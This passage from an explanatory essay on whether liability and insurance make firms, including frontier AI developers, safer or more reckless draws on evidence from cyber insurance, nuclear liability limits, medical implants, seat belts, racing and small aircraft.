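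- **Audits and coaching.** Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill handles its waste. Product liability insurers review designs, quality controls and warnings, and also ask about sales volume, so they can charge for activity as well as carelessness.
- **Deductibles.** These leave the firm with a reason to prevent accidents.
- **Conditions of cover.** An insurer may require certain precautions and refuse to pay if the firm did not take them. It may also cancel a policy if the firm lied on its application. Checking applications closely only after a claim is much cheaper than checking them all, and the threat encourages honesty from everyone.
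- **Refusal.** An insurer can turn a firm away altogether. This restrains the firm only if it needs the cover. Many AI developers do, because business customers expect their suppliers to carry general liability and cyber policies, though insurers have begun to exclude AI from some ordinary policies.

Insurers have also improved public safety. American car insurers set up an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Insurers also developed many of the fire-prevention standards that builders and lawmakers later adopted. Ben-Shahar and Logue's most direct evidence on accident rates comes from workers' compensation, under which American employers must insure against injuries at work, whoever is at fault. Insurers adjust premiums to each employer's record, and there is some evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger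 firms.

These are real achievements, but most involve common physical accidents, which give insurers plenty of claims to learn from. They also do not always show that insurance made people safer than they would have been without it. Trout cites a study in which American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became 30% safer. This is good evidence for monitoring, but the drivers were insured before and after, so the study does not show how they would have driven without insurance.

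Insurers also care only about the losses they pay for. If a careful firm owes nothing under negligence, its insurer has little reason to charge for the harm that remains, or to reward the firm for exceeding the standard. In the earlier example, an insurer would accept care of 2 and be indifferent between five uses and eight. Insurance can therefore enforce a liability rule, but it usually won't address harm that the rule leaves out.

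### Trout's framework

Trout combines these effects in a framework for predicting whether insurance will reduce harm. Trout's employer sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the answer. He discloses this and says that the company did not fund the research.

The framework has two steps. The first is to find out whether something already makes firms take too little care, which gives insurance room to help. The second is to judge whether insurers are likely to make use of that room. The model behind it can be worked through like this:

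1. Ask how much care firms take without insurance. It may be too little because they are judgment-proof, expect a government bailout, face fierce competition, or underestimate rare disasters.
2. Subtract the care they stop taking because an insurer will pay.
3. Add the care that results from insurers' premiums, audits, conditions and research.
4. Compare the result with the care that firms took without insurance. If it is higher, there is a net regulatory effect, and if it is lower, moral hazard has won.

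To see how this works, give the best level of care for society a score of 100.

| | Distorted market, active insurer | Distorted market, passive insurer | Market without distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care without insurance | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| After moral hazard | 45 | 45 | 85 |
| After insurers' efforts | 70 | 55 | 95 |
| Net effect | +10 | −5 | −5 |

In the last column, even a good insurer can at best return care to 100. Insurance can improve on the uninsured market only if that market already had a problem. The case for insuring AI developers is therefore strongest if they are currently careless.

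Trout then asks where insurers are likely to do well.

| | Makes a net regulatory effect more likely | Makes it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | Strangers | Customers, who can already avoid unsafe products |
| Losses | Rare and very large | Small and frequent |
| Policyholders | A few large firms | Many consumers or small businesses |
| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual owned by its policyholders | A general insurer owned by investors |
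| Liability | Clear, strict and stable | Unsettled and easy to dispute |
| Claims | Arrive soon after the mistake | Arrive decades later |

Most of these conditions concern whether careful supervision is worth the expense to the insurer. It is worthwhile to inspect one large plant but not thousands of small shops. Industry insiders told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more attention than others. If claims take decades to arrive, as they did for asbestos, the firm may have closed by the time the insurer discovers the problem. Studies of environmental insurance fit this pattern. Insurance sometimes seems to make firms behave worse on routine pollution and at best helps slightly, but it appears to reduce catastrophic risks such as leaks from storage tanks.

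The best-known success is in American nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realised that one careless operator could ruin the whole industry. They set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. They also set up a mutual insurer, which accepts only members of the institute and uses the institute's inspections to set premiums. Safety standards then rose substantially.

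This case is better evidence for a combination of mutual insurance, peer pressure and a strong regulator than for insurance alone. The operators already had liability insurance before the accident, from a specialist insurer that employs nuclear engineers. The government could also withdraw their licences, and the institute once leaked damaging information to the regulator to force out a plant owner's chief executive.

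### What Trout recommends for frontier AI

Frontier AI developers, which build the most advanced general-purpose systems, meet several of these conditions. There are few of them, the possible losses are very large, and many victims would be strangers to the developers. Trout expects compulsory insurance to add little for everyday product failures, because customers already push developers to fix them and a voluntary insurance market is growing. His employer sells in that market, so he is not simply recommending more of its product.

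He used to treat the judgment-proof problem as the main reason for compulsory insurance, but changed his mind. Commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. On 2025 finances, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, although several start-ups probably could not. He now puts more weight on the race for customers, the temptation to let rivals pay for safety research, and the optimism of founders. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. That guess raises a problem for his own proposal. If a $20 billion loss would not change their behaviour, a premium based on a small chance of that loss might not either, and the restraint would then have to come from the insurer's conditions and inspections.

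Trout therefore wants governments to require cover for catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, a single specialist mutual would insure all the major developers. Each would then have a say in the others' safety standards, and the mutual could fund research without a rival insurer benefiting from it. He would not let a developer meet the requirement through a pure captive, an insurer that covers only the company that owns it. He also prefers strict liability for a narrow set of catastrophes, because it is harder to escape by legal manoeuvring.

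Trout's proposal fits his framework well, but the framework rests mainly on economic theory. He does not try to measure how large the effects are, and he accepts that few studies can show whether insurance itself made policyholders safer. A single insurer would also have no competitor to expose its mistakes. If it relied on a poor safety test, every major developer could pass that same test.

### What went wrong in cyber insurance

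The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Trout cites among the sceptics of regulation by insurance, argue that most of what insurers do merely repairs the damage that insurance has caused. They regard a deductible, for example, as an absence of insurance. A firm that pays the first $10 million of a loss is careful about that $10 million because it has no cover for it. A deductible can therefore make an insured firm behave more like an uninsured one, but no better than one. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a surprisingly large effect. That is a good reason to include one in a policy, but it does not show that the policy reduces harm overall.

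The sceptics also point to insurers that charged too little to win customers, failed to work together, or helped firms avoid lawsuits without making anyone safer. Employers' insurers, for example, have focused more on teaching companies how to avoid being sued for discrimination than on whether their workplaces were fair. A liability insurer can save money by preventing either harm or claims, and tends to choose whichever is cheaper.

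Cyber insurance is probably the most relevant warning for AI. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) report that cyber insurers tried for more than two decades to reduce their customers' overall exposure to attacks, but their demands had little effect. They describe several connected failures.

Insurers did not know how often cyberattacks happened, because companies had to report breaches of personal data but could keep most other incidents secret. Attackers also changed their methods, so old claims did not predict new ones well. A wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020, in which criminals locked companies' files and demanded payment, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

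Insurers also could not tell which customers were safe. They relied on long questionnaires, which might cover whether a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. Closer inspection would have annoyed customers, who could go to a less demanding insurer. Insurers therefore based most premiums on a company's revenue and industry, and improving security often did little to lower a company's premium.

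Insurers required common protections such as firewalls but had little evidence about which ones worked best. To reduce losses, they hired lawyers to manage investigations, and those lawyers sometimes did not want the details written down in case a victim used them in court. This made it harder for insurers to learn from their own claims how to prevent losses.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect many of the same problems with AI. They make an exception for self-driving cars, whose crashes are visible and frequent enough to study. Cases where a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an AI agent sends money to the wrong account are much harder to count, and there is little agreement on how to prevent them. A fault in one widely used model could also affect thousands of policyholders at once. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer laws that make companies report risks and incidents, such as California's S.B. 53, although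 they admit that regulators do not know which safeguards work best either.

This is strong evidence that selling insurance does not automatically produce safety, but weaker evidence that insurance makes companies reckless, because they might have had equally poor security without it. In Trout's terms, cyber insurers made too little effort, but the size of the moral hazard is unknown. He points out that a few large insurers now invest heavily in modelling cyber risk, and thinks prices are reasonable overall. But an insurer can profit by pricing risk accurately on average, even if its customers become no safer.

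AI insurers may do better if they test systems themselves. ElevenLabs passed thousands of tests before it got cover, which is much more demanding than filling in a questionnaire. The value of such tests depends on whether systems that do well in them go on to cause fewer losses, and whether an insurer would turn away a paying customer that did badly.

### How to tell which effect is winning

Premiums, unlike the number of policies sold, can help show whether a new market is following workers' compensation or cyber insurance. If two firms have the same revenue and offer the same service, but one has half as many incidents per use, an insurer that charges both about the same premium is not rewarding safety.

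It would help to know how many applicants insurers turn away, what changes they require of the others, and whether they check later that those changes were made. A condition that almost every applicant already meets makes little difference. An insurer that pays for engineers and shares what it learns from accidents is more likely to reduce harm than one that spends mainly on lawyers and keeps its accident reports secret.

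Comparing insured firms with uninsured ones could be misleading. Trout reports that people who buy more insurance against natural disasters also tend to take more precautions, apparently because worried people do both. Insured AI firms might likewise look safer even if insurance had made them less careful. A law that required cover only for firms above a certain size would allow a better test. Researchers could compare firms just above and just below the threshold, before and after the law took effect. They would need to count uses as well as incidents, in case growth in use cancelled out a fall in the incident rate.

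Rare catastrophes are much harder to study. If ten developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance of five years without one is about 61%. If insurers cut the risk in half, the chance rises to about 78%. Researchers could therefore learn very little from five quiet years about whether the insurers had helped. They would have to look instead at near misses, and at how often insurers found a dangerous fault and got the developer to fix it before release.

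## The case that faster adoption is a proper aim

Some people accept that liability rules and insurance lead to more automation, and count this as a success. They argue that if a machine makes fewer mistakes than the people now doing the work, keeping it off the market also causes harm, although nobody can sue over an accident that an unused machine would have prevented.

Lior (2023), in *Innovating Liability*, argues that insurance has helped societies take up dangerous technologies since the Industrial Revolution. When factories replaced small workshops in Britain, a single fire could destroy far more property, and fire insurers' old figures were of little use. The insurers kept selling cover and lost money at first, but they learned from the claims, adjusted their premiums, and pushed owners towards safer materials and mill designs. Lior adds that insurance can pay victims before courts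 decide who is liable, which makes people more willing to try something new, and therefore wants regulators to ensure that cover is available.

Gregory Allen makes a stronger claim in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He says that for many businesses, an activity they cannot insure is effectively prohibited. In 2012, for example, the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so Iran's exports plummeted.

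### Comparing the machine with the person it replaces

Faster adoption is good if it leaves people better off than having humans do the same work, counting both harms and benefits. Liability can distort this comparison if a firm pays for all of a machine's errors but would have paid for only some of the human errors the machine prevents.

Suppose a clinic can give a task to a doctor or to one of two machines, and each error does $1 million of harm. The doctor makes 3 errors per 100,000 tasks, so the expected harm is $30 per task. The clinic pays only a third of this, because many errors are not negligent or never lead to a claim. The first machine makes 2 errors per 100,000 tasks and the second makes 4. Either would save the clinic $5 per task in running costs.

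| What the clinic pays for | Its gain per task from the safer machine | Its gain per task from the worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| All machine harm, a third of the doctor's | −$5 | −$25 |
| A third of both | $8.33 | $1.67 |
| All of both | $15 | −$5 |

The last row also shows the gain to society. Under the first rule, the clinic rejects a machine that would save money and prevent injuries, which is the problem that worries supporters of faster adoption. But reducing liability for the machine to match the doctor's leads the clinic to accept the worse machine as well. Charging the clinic in full for both the machine's errors and the doctor's leads it to choose correctly in each case, but this would mean more liability for human mistakes, which few supporters of faster adoption ask for.

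### Evidence that liability keeps products off the market

The best evidence that liability can block useful products comes from medical implants. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt after its products failed. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the raw material. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. These suppliers earned very little of their revenue from implants, so many stopped selling to implant makers, including those whose devices had nothing to do with the lawsuits.

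*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants so that their failures do not drive the result. Patenting in the two groups followed similar trends before 1990, but afterwards implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. The fall was larger among American inventors than among foreign ones, who had easier access to other suppliers. The number of implant operations did not fall comparably, which suggests that patients had not lost interest. Applications to sell new high-risk implants also fell by an estimated 50%.

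In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers of implant materials from most liability, as long as they did not help design, test or make the implant and their materials were not defective. Implant patenting recovered within four or five years. The exemption probably helped, but manufacturers had also been looking for new suppliers and offering to cover the old ones' legal costs.

This is strong evidence that liability reduced innovation, but it does not show how many patients would have been better off with the missing implants. Galasso and Luo estimate the lost value at $4.1 billion or more a year, using later research on how much hospitals, patients and manufacturers gain from an additional choice of device. They call the figure illustrative, and it does not fully subtract the injuries the missing devices might have caused. Highly cited patents declined along with obscure ones, which suggests that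 the lost ideas were not all minor, although citations measure an idea's influence on later inventors rather than its safety for patients.

Galasso and Luo expect the same problem in industries where large companies supply many small ones, the small ones could easily go bankrupt, and the harm is hard to predict. They name AI as a natural example. A company that sells a general-purpose model to thousands of start-ups resembles DuPont in this respect. But an exemption for AI developers could go well beyond the one Congress gave suppliers of plastic, because it would protect the company that designed the model giving the bad advice, and DuPont did not design the jaw implant.

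Liability can also encourage innovation, because firms that pay for injuries have a reason to invent safer products. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) found that liability costs, at their average level, raised manufacturers' research intensity by 15%. The effect turned negative only when costs were very high. The study compared large American firms at one point in time, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect.

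Viscusi later argued, in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, that American courts award damages that are too large and unpredictable, and are especially hard on unfamiliar products. He cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd that linked limits on liability in some states to 24,000 fewer accidental deaths over two decades. But his earlier results with Moore suggest that moderate liability increases research, so they support limits on extreme awards much better than a general reduction in liability.

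The effect was also more limited when device makers themselves were sued. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was fighting a mass lawsuit over one type of device, its chance of applying to sell a new device of that type fell by about 40%. These lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered around the second year after a lawsuit ended, and the firms did not cut back on other types of device or on patents.

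Devices introduced during and after the lawsuits had fewer reported injuries and deaths. They may have been safer, but doctors may also have used them less, and the study had no data on use. The firms filed a larger share of safety-related patents during the lawsuits, which fits the first explanation. Galasso and Luo conclude that American liability does not substantially discourage investment in innovation in general. Some of the delay still looks wasteful. Firms seem to postpone redesigns partly because a victim's lawyer could present the new design as proof that the old one was defective.

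### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

Congress has already used a liability rule to get a dangerous technology onto the market. In the 1950s it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations, but insurers would not cover the worst accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much the industry would have to pay, and the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes that limit as crucial to establishing the industry. Congress has since extended the system to the end of 2065. After an accident at a large reactor, the money for the public now comes from three places:

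1. The plant's own liability insurance pays the first $500 million.
2. The owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge if necessary.
3. Above about $16.3 billion, the industry owes nothing more. Congress decides whether to pay the remaining victims and where to find the money.

In return, reactor owners accept all liability for harm to the public, and after a severe release of radiation they give up most of their legal defences. Victims can therefore win their cases more easily, but they collect less money if the accident is bad enough.

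Critics call the limit a subsidy because the industry does not have to insure against its worst accidents. Damage to the public from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. The industry's limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion.

Sharing the cost also weakens each owner's incentive to prevent accidents. If an accident did $10 billion of damage, the plant's insurer would pay $500 million and the owners would split the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million per reactor. The owner of the reactor that failed would pay no more per reactor than any other owner. This arrangement creates a clear moral hazard, but it also gives every owner a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants.

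Supporters note that no American nuclear accident since 1957 has used up the first layer of insurance. Three Mile Island, the most expensive, cost the insurers about $71 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurance staff gave evacuated families money for living expenses, and the insurers later repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. The last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

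That record counts against the claim that the Act made reactors recklessly dangerous, but very rare accidents could still be a serious problem. Running 95 reactors for 40 years gives 3,800 reactor-years. If each reactor had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident too large for the first layer, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 2%, but if the yearly chance were 1 in 10,000, it would be 68%. The United States also has no comparable group of reactors without a liability limit, and the government inspected the plants throughout.

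Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the nuclear industry's mutual insurer, helped raise safety standards after Three Mile Island. It mainly insures the owners' own property, and it is the only company providing the on-site cover that regulators require for cleaning up a damaged plant. An accident that releases radiation usually also wrecks an expensive reactor, so the insurer has a strong reason to prevent one even though the law limits the industry's liability to the public. AI development often lacks this safeguard, because a chatbot can harm people with bad advice without damaging its developer's property.

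Allen suggests preparing a similar system for AI catastrophes, with private insurance paying first, an industry-funded pool second, and the government last. An industry report he cites puts the first layer at about $500 million and the pool in the low tens of billions. He also sees an important difference in that reactors are few and regulators know where they are, unlike the many businesses that rely on the same AI model.

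### AI insurance in 2026

Most business insurance policies written before generative AI became popular don't mention it, and people generally assume these policies cover it. Insurers are now preparing to exclude it. Standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and more than 60 American insurance groups, including AIG, Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers and W.R. Berkley, have filed to adopt AI exclusions. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests.

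Berkley's wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose its cover because the person suing it alleged that it used AI. But filing for an exclusion only gives an insurer the option to use it, and AIG says it has no current plans to do so. In July, Verisk, whose subsidiary writes the standard wording, confirmed that it was drafting more exclusions for AI agents, which act with little human direction.

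Meanwhile, a small group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI.

| Seller | What it covers | Main limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model that performs worse than promised | Insurer and customer agree on a target accuracy or error rate |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Losses from AI agents | Up to $50 million, with a safety certificate and outside tests every quarter |
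| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Aimed at medium and large businesses that use it |
| AXA XL | Tampering with training data, and some legal violations | Only for companies developing or deploying their own generative models |

Other insurers have added AI cover to existing products. CFC put explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley asks customers how they manage AI before it will insure them. The amounts of cover are still small for the largest developers. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that it is paying from its own funds.

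Allen predicts that exclusions will slow adoption, but he does not measure any slowdown. Fathom, which sponsored his paper, developed the system of licensed AI inspectors that he recommends as a remedy. His best figures come from a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. The survey shows that businesses want insurance, but many of them might use AI without it. The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect fears about uninsurable AI to prove exaggerated, partly because existing policies are already paying some claims.

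Researchers could use the new exclusions to test whether losing AI cover slows adoption. States differ in which exclusions they approve, and businesses renew their policies at different times, so researchers could compare companies that lost their AI cover with similar ones that kept it, and see which cancelled or delayed AI projects. They should also record what the projects were, because losing a risky medical chatbot and losing a harmless scheduling tool would count equally in adoption figures.

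Insurance could also slow some firms down. Trout points out that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and industry, can discourage excessive use.

### Who gains and who is harmed

The main objection to treating adoption as a success is that the people who gain from a system are often not the people it harms. Suppose a system is worth $8 million to the firm that runs it and $4 million to its customers, but does $15 million of harm to strangers. If the firm must pay for all the harm, it will not run the system. If a liability limit leaves the strangers to bear $10 million of it, the firm pays $5 million and still makes $3 million. Adoption rises and the firm and its customers are better off, but society as a whole loses $3 million.

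Adoption is good evidence of a net benefit only when the people who choose the system bear its full costs. Insurance comes close to meeting this condition if it pays every victim and the premium reflects the risk. A limit on liability may produce just as much adoption by leaving victims unpaid.

AI contracts already move much of the risk away from developers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the amount the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other developers offer similar terms. A small company that pays $500 a month could recover at most $6,000 if the model's mistake cost it $1 million. If the company then went bankrupt, a person injured by the mistake might get very little. Large developers protect their customers against copyright claims, but not against claims for injury or discrimination.

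Supporters of faster adoption can reply that the people who bear the risk often also get the benefit. A new heart valve may help a patient live longer, but it will hurt that same patient if it fails. The patients who might get the wrong drug from Utah's prescription chatbot are also the ones who might otherwise miss their medication. The argument is much weaker for software that screens job applicants, because the employer saves time while a wrongly rejected applicant misses out on the job.

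Compensation can make such trades fairer, but it works best for injuries that a court can trace and put a price on. Trout cites the slow closure of American newsrooms as a harm that courts handle badly, because social media algorithms are only one of several causes and most people affected barely notice their loss. An insurer would have almost no claims to pay for harm like this, so its premiums would give the companies responsible no reason to restrain themselves.

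## Driving and flying: do protected users take more risk?

Drivers and pilots share the danger they create, so if protection leads even them to take more risk, it could have a larger effect on firms whose mistakes hurt only other people. Governments have also counted crashes for decades, so researchers can measure what happened after a safeguard was introduced.

In 1966 the United States adopted its first car safety rules, which required seat belts and other devices in all vehicles. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman recalls asking a research assistant to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. The assistant could not find any benefit. They looked further and concluded that the rules caused more accidents but made each one less harmful, so about as many drivers died as before.

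That conclusion depended on using trends in national statistics to predict how many people would have died without the rules. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, argued that Peltzman had used the wrong statistics. Once Robertson accounted for motorcycle involvement, the rules seemed to have saved lives, and there was no sign that pedestrians had been harmed as a result. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some extra risk, but the protection from the devices appeared to "swamp" it.

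Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in to redo it. He still defends the theory and says his critics accept it too and dispute only the size of the effect.

### How much do seat belts help?

Researchers still dispute how much seat belts reduce deaths. Maheshri and Winston (2026) report in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that crash tests and studies of police accident reports suggest a reduction of 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. They attribute the gap mainly to the methods of the first two kinds of study. Crash tests have no driver who might speed up, and police reports cover only crashes that happened, so neither can show whether belts change the number of crashes.

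The reasoning is easy to follow if the risk of death is split in two:

**chance of dying = chance of a crash × chance of dying in that crash**

Suppose seat belts halve the chance of dying in a crash, but people who wear them crash 20% more often. Their overall risk of dying in a crash falls by 40%, because 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. A study of crash reports would still show a 50% reduction.

But extra risk-taking probably does not explain the whole gap. For a 50% benefit to shrink to 10%, belted drivers would have to crash 80% more often, which is hard to believe. Part of the gap may exist because careful people are more likely to buckle up, which makes belts look more effective than they are. The state studies also rely on seat-belt laws, which change the habits of only some drivers. If a law raises belt use from 50% to 70%, and belts halve the risk of death, deaths fall by about 13% even if nobody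 drives differently.

Maheshri and Winston also note that belt use in the United States rose from about 70% in 2000 to 92% in 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2%. This is weak support for the lower estimate, since Americans also drove more miles in 2023 and had smartphones to distract them. For belts, at least, the evidence fits a partial offset much better than a complete one. The offset may be larger for airbags and antilock brakes. Maheshri and Winston cite their own earlier work with Fred Mannering, in which riskier driving appeared to cancel the benefit of early versions.

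### Racing drivers

Car racing is a cleaner test because the rules require every driver to use the same safety equipment. Sobel and Nesbit's *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (2007) studied NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, using race and accident records from 1972 to 1993 (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that they could see how the same drivers behaved on the same tracks, in the same weather, as the cars became safer. The drivers had more accidents but fewer injuries.

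*Rubbin' Is Racin'* (Pope and Tollison, 2010) later found the same pattern after NASCAR required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. According to a passage quoted by Econlib, the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers, but accidents per race went up. That put spectators and pit crews, whom the restraint didn't protect, in more danger.

The economist Andrew Maness studied 662 races from 1994 to 2013 and estimated that drivers became up to 3.8% more reckless when they became 10% safer, according to the blog Sex, Drugs, Economics (2014). If a driver's risk of injury is the number of crashes times the harm in each, it still falls by at least 6.6% (0.9 × 1.038 = 0.934). But the driver's equipment doesn't protect a mechanic in the pit lane, whose risk could rise by the full 3.8%.

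Formula One had a larger offset in its early years. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers reacted most to changes that made a crash less likely to kill them.

Offsets are probably larger in racing than on ordinary roads. Racing drivers have more to gain from speed, know exactly what equipment they have, and practise at the limit of what the car can do. Most other drivers don't know how much safer their car is than their last one, and they have to watch for speed cameras. The racing studies show that the effect is real, but their numbers are a poor guide to how a commuter will respond to a safer car.

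### Pilots who could no longer sue

Studies of safety equipment test for risk compensation, and studies of changes in liability can reveal moral hazard. The best evidence comes from small private aircraft in the United States.

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had nearly destroyed the companies that made small aircraft. Cessna, Beech and Piper had been building aircraft since around 1930, and owners could sue them over any of those aircraft. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended the maker's liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. This immediately ended makers' liability for about two-thirds of the fleet. By one official estimate, lawsuits against a typical maker fell from 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001.

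Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, studied how owners and pilots responded. This is normally hard to measure because a change in liability affects both makers and customers. The maker may build a less safe product while the customer becomes more careful, and accident figures show only the combined result. Here the aircraft were at least 18 years old and their makers could do little about them, so any sudden change in accidents had to come from the owners and pilots.

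Helland and Tabarrok also had to rule out the effects of age, since old aircraft may be more dangerous or fly less. They compared aircraft of the same make and model on either side of the 18-year limit, before and after the law, while allowing risk to change smoothly with age. They also controlled for the year, the year of manufacture and how the owner used the aircraft. Their 2008 working paper reports several versions of the test.

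| Test | Change in an aircraft's yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| Aircraft over 18, before and after the law | −11.2% |
| Aircraft that turned 18 after the law, 1995–2003 | −11.6% |
| Aircraft aged 19 compared with those aged 17 | About −15%, but could be chance |
| An imaginary law passed in 1987 | No fall |

The published version put the fall at 13.6%, as Tabarrok reported in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* on his blog, Marginal Revolution. It is reassuring that the first two rows agree, because the first depends mostly on the law's sudden arrival in 1994 and the second on aircraft turning 18 at different times over nine years. The last row matters because, if aircraft became safer at 18 for some other reason, an imaginary law should have appeared to work as well as the real one.

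Suppose an inspection costs $400 and lowers the chance of a $500,000 accident by 0.1 percentage points, reducing the expected loss by $500. An owner who can't sue the maker saves the full $500, so he pays for the inspection. An owner who expects to recover 30% of any loss from the maker saves only $350, so he skips it.

Much of the change came from flying less and flying differently. In the working paper, the share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%. The share of flying time at night fell by about two-thirds, from an average of 13%. Night flying is more dangerous because accidents are more often fatal: 28% of those at night killed somebody, compared with 15% by day. Total hours flown also seemed to fall, but the data were too coarse to be sure, and the survey covered only two years after the law.

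Care was harder to measure because the records of seat belts and inspections came from accidents, and careful pilots have fewer of those. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators had blamed entirely on the weather, which should happen to careful and careless pilots at more similar rates. In these accidents, pilots of planes whose makers were no longer liable were more likely to wear seat belts, file a flight plan and have had an inspection within the year, and overall they took about 10% more of the recorded precautions. In the full set of accidents the increase was only about 1%, so the result depends on the weather accidents being a fair sample.

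The working paper found that the fall was in minor accidents, plausibly because pilots already had every reason to avoid serious ones, even without a financial incentive. In the published version, major accidents that did not involve mechanical failure also fell. The working paper's estimate of 58 fewer deaths a year should therefore be treated with caution, because it assumes that deaths fell in line with accidents in general.

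The study is strong evidence that a maker's liability can make its customers less careful. It does not show that liability makes aircraft more dangerous overall, because it deliberately leaves out how makers design new ones. Pilots are also unusually well informed and heavily regulated. They lobbied for the law themselves because they worried that nobody would build new aircraft.

Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found that aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new aircraft fell by 90%. Owners kept flying old aircraft, which raised the accident rate by an estimated 25% to 35%. Others bought home-built aircraft, which crash more often. Liability can therefore increase harm even without moral hazard, since nobody here had become careless.

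Insurance seems to have a similar effect on drivers. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used the fact that American states made car insurance compulsory at different times between 1970 and 1998. They found that being insured made drivers less careful and led to more deaths. The fear of being hurt in a crash, which Parsons expects to keep motorists careful, evidently does not remove moral hazard altogether.

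### When the car does part of the driving

Partial automation steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. In two month-long studies from 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the crash-testing body funded by American insurers, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to examine how well drivers did this. The cars and software are now several years old, so the results are best treated as historical.

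IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study in which 29 volunteers drove a 2017 Volvo with the Pilot Assist system for a month. They ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the system on than off. Volvo updated the software twice during the study, so the volunteers were split into three groups. Two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third, which had the newest attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

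The comparison uses the same people driving by hand, which makes it fairly convincing. But drivers choose when to switch the system on. Someone who wants to answer a message may wait for a quiet stretch of motorway and then turn on Pilot Assist. Some of the distraction may therefore have moved to safer moments instead of adding to the total.

The other study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla with Autopilot. The car monitored their attention by detecting slight turns of the wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light, then added sounds, and finally slowed to a stop and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip. In a little over 12,000 miles, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough.

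*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate of first reminders rose by 26% from the first week to the fourth, while the rate of more serious warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned how long they could look away and how to silence the reminder by nudging the wheel instead of paying attention. They also spent more time looking off the road and doing other things around the warnings, so the fall in serious warnings alone makes the system look more successful than it was.

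This resembles Shavell's point about negligence, that people take the kinds of care that somebody can check. A nudge would be less likely to work on a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, though a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. The study is also very small, with only 14 drivers, 12 of them men, and one person caused 12 of the 16 lockouts.

Neither study measured crashes. Drivers could be more distracted and still have fewer accidents if the car handles most dangers better than they would, which depends on the system.

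### What the crash records add

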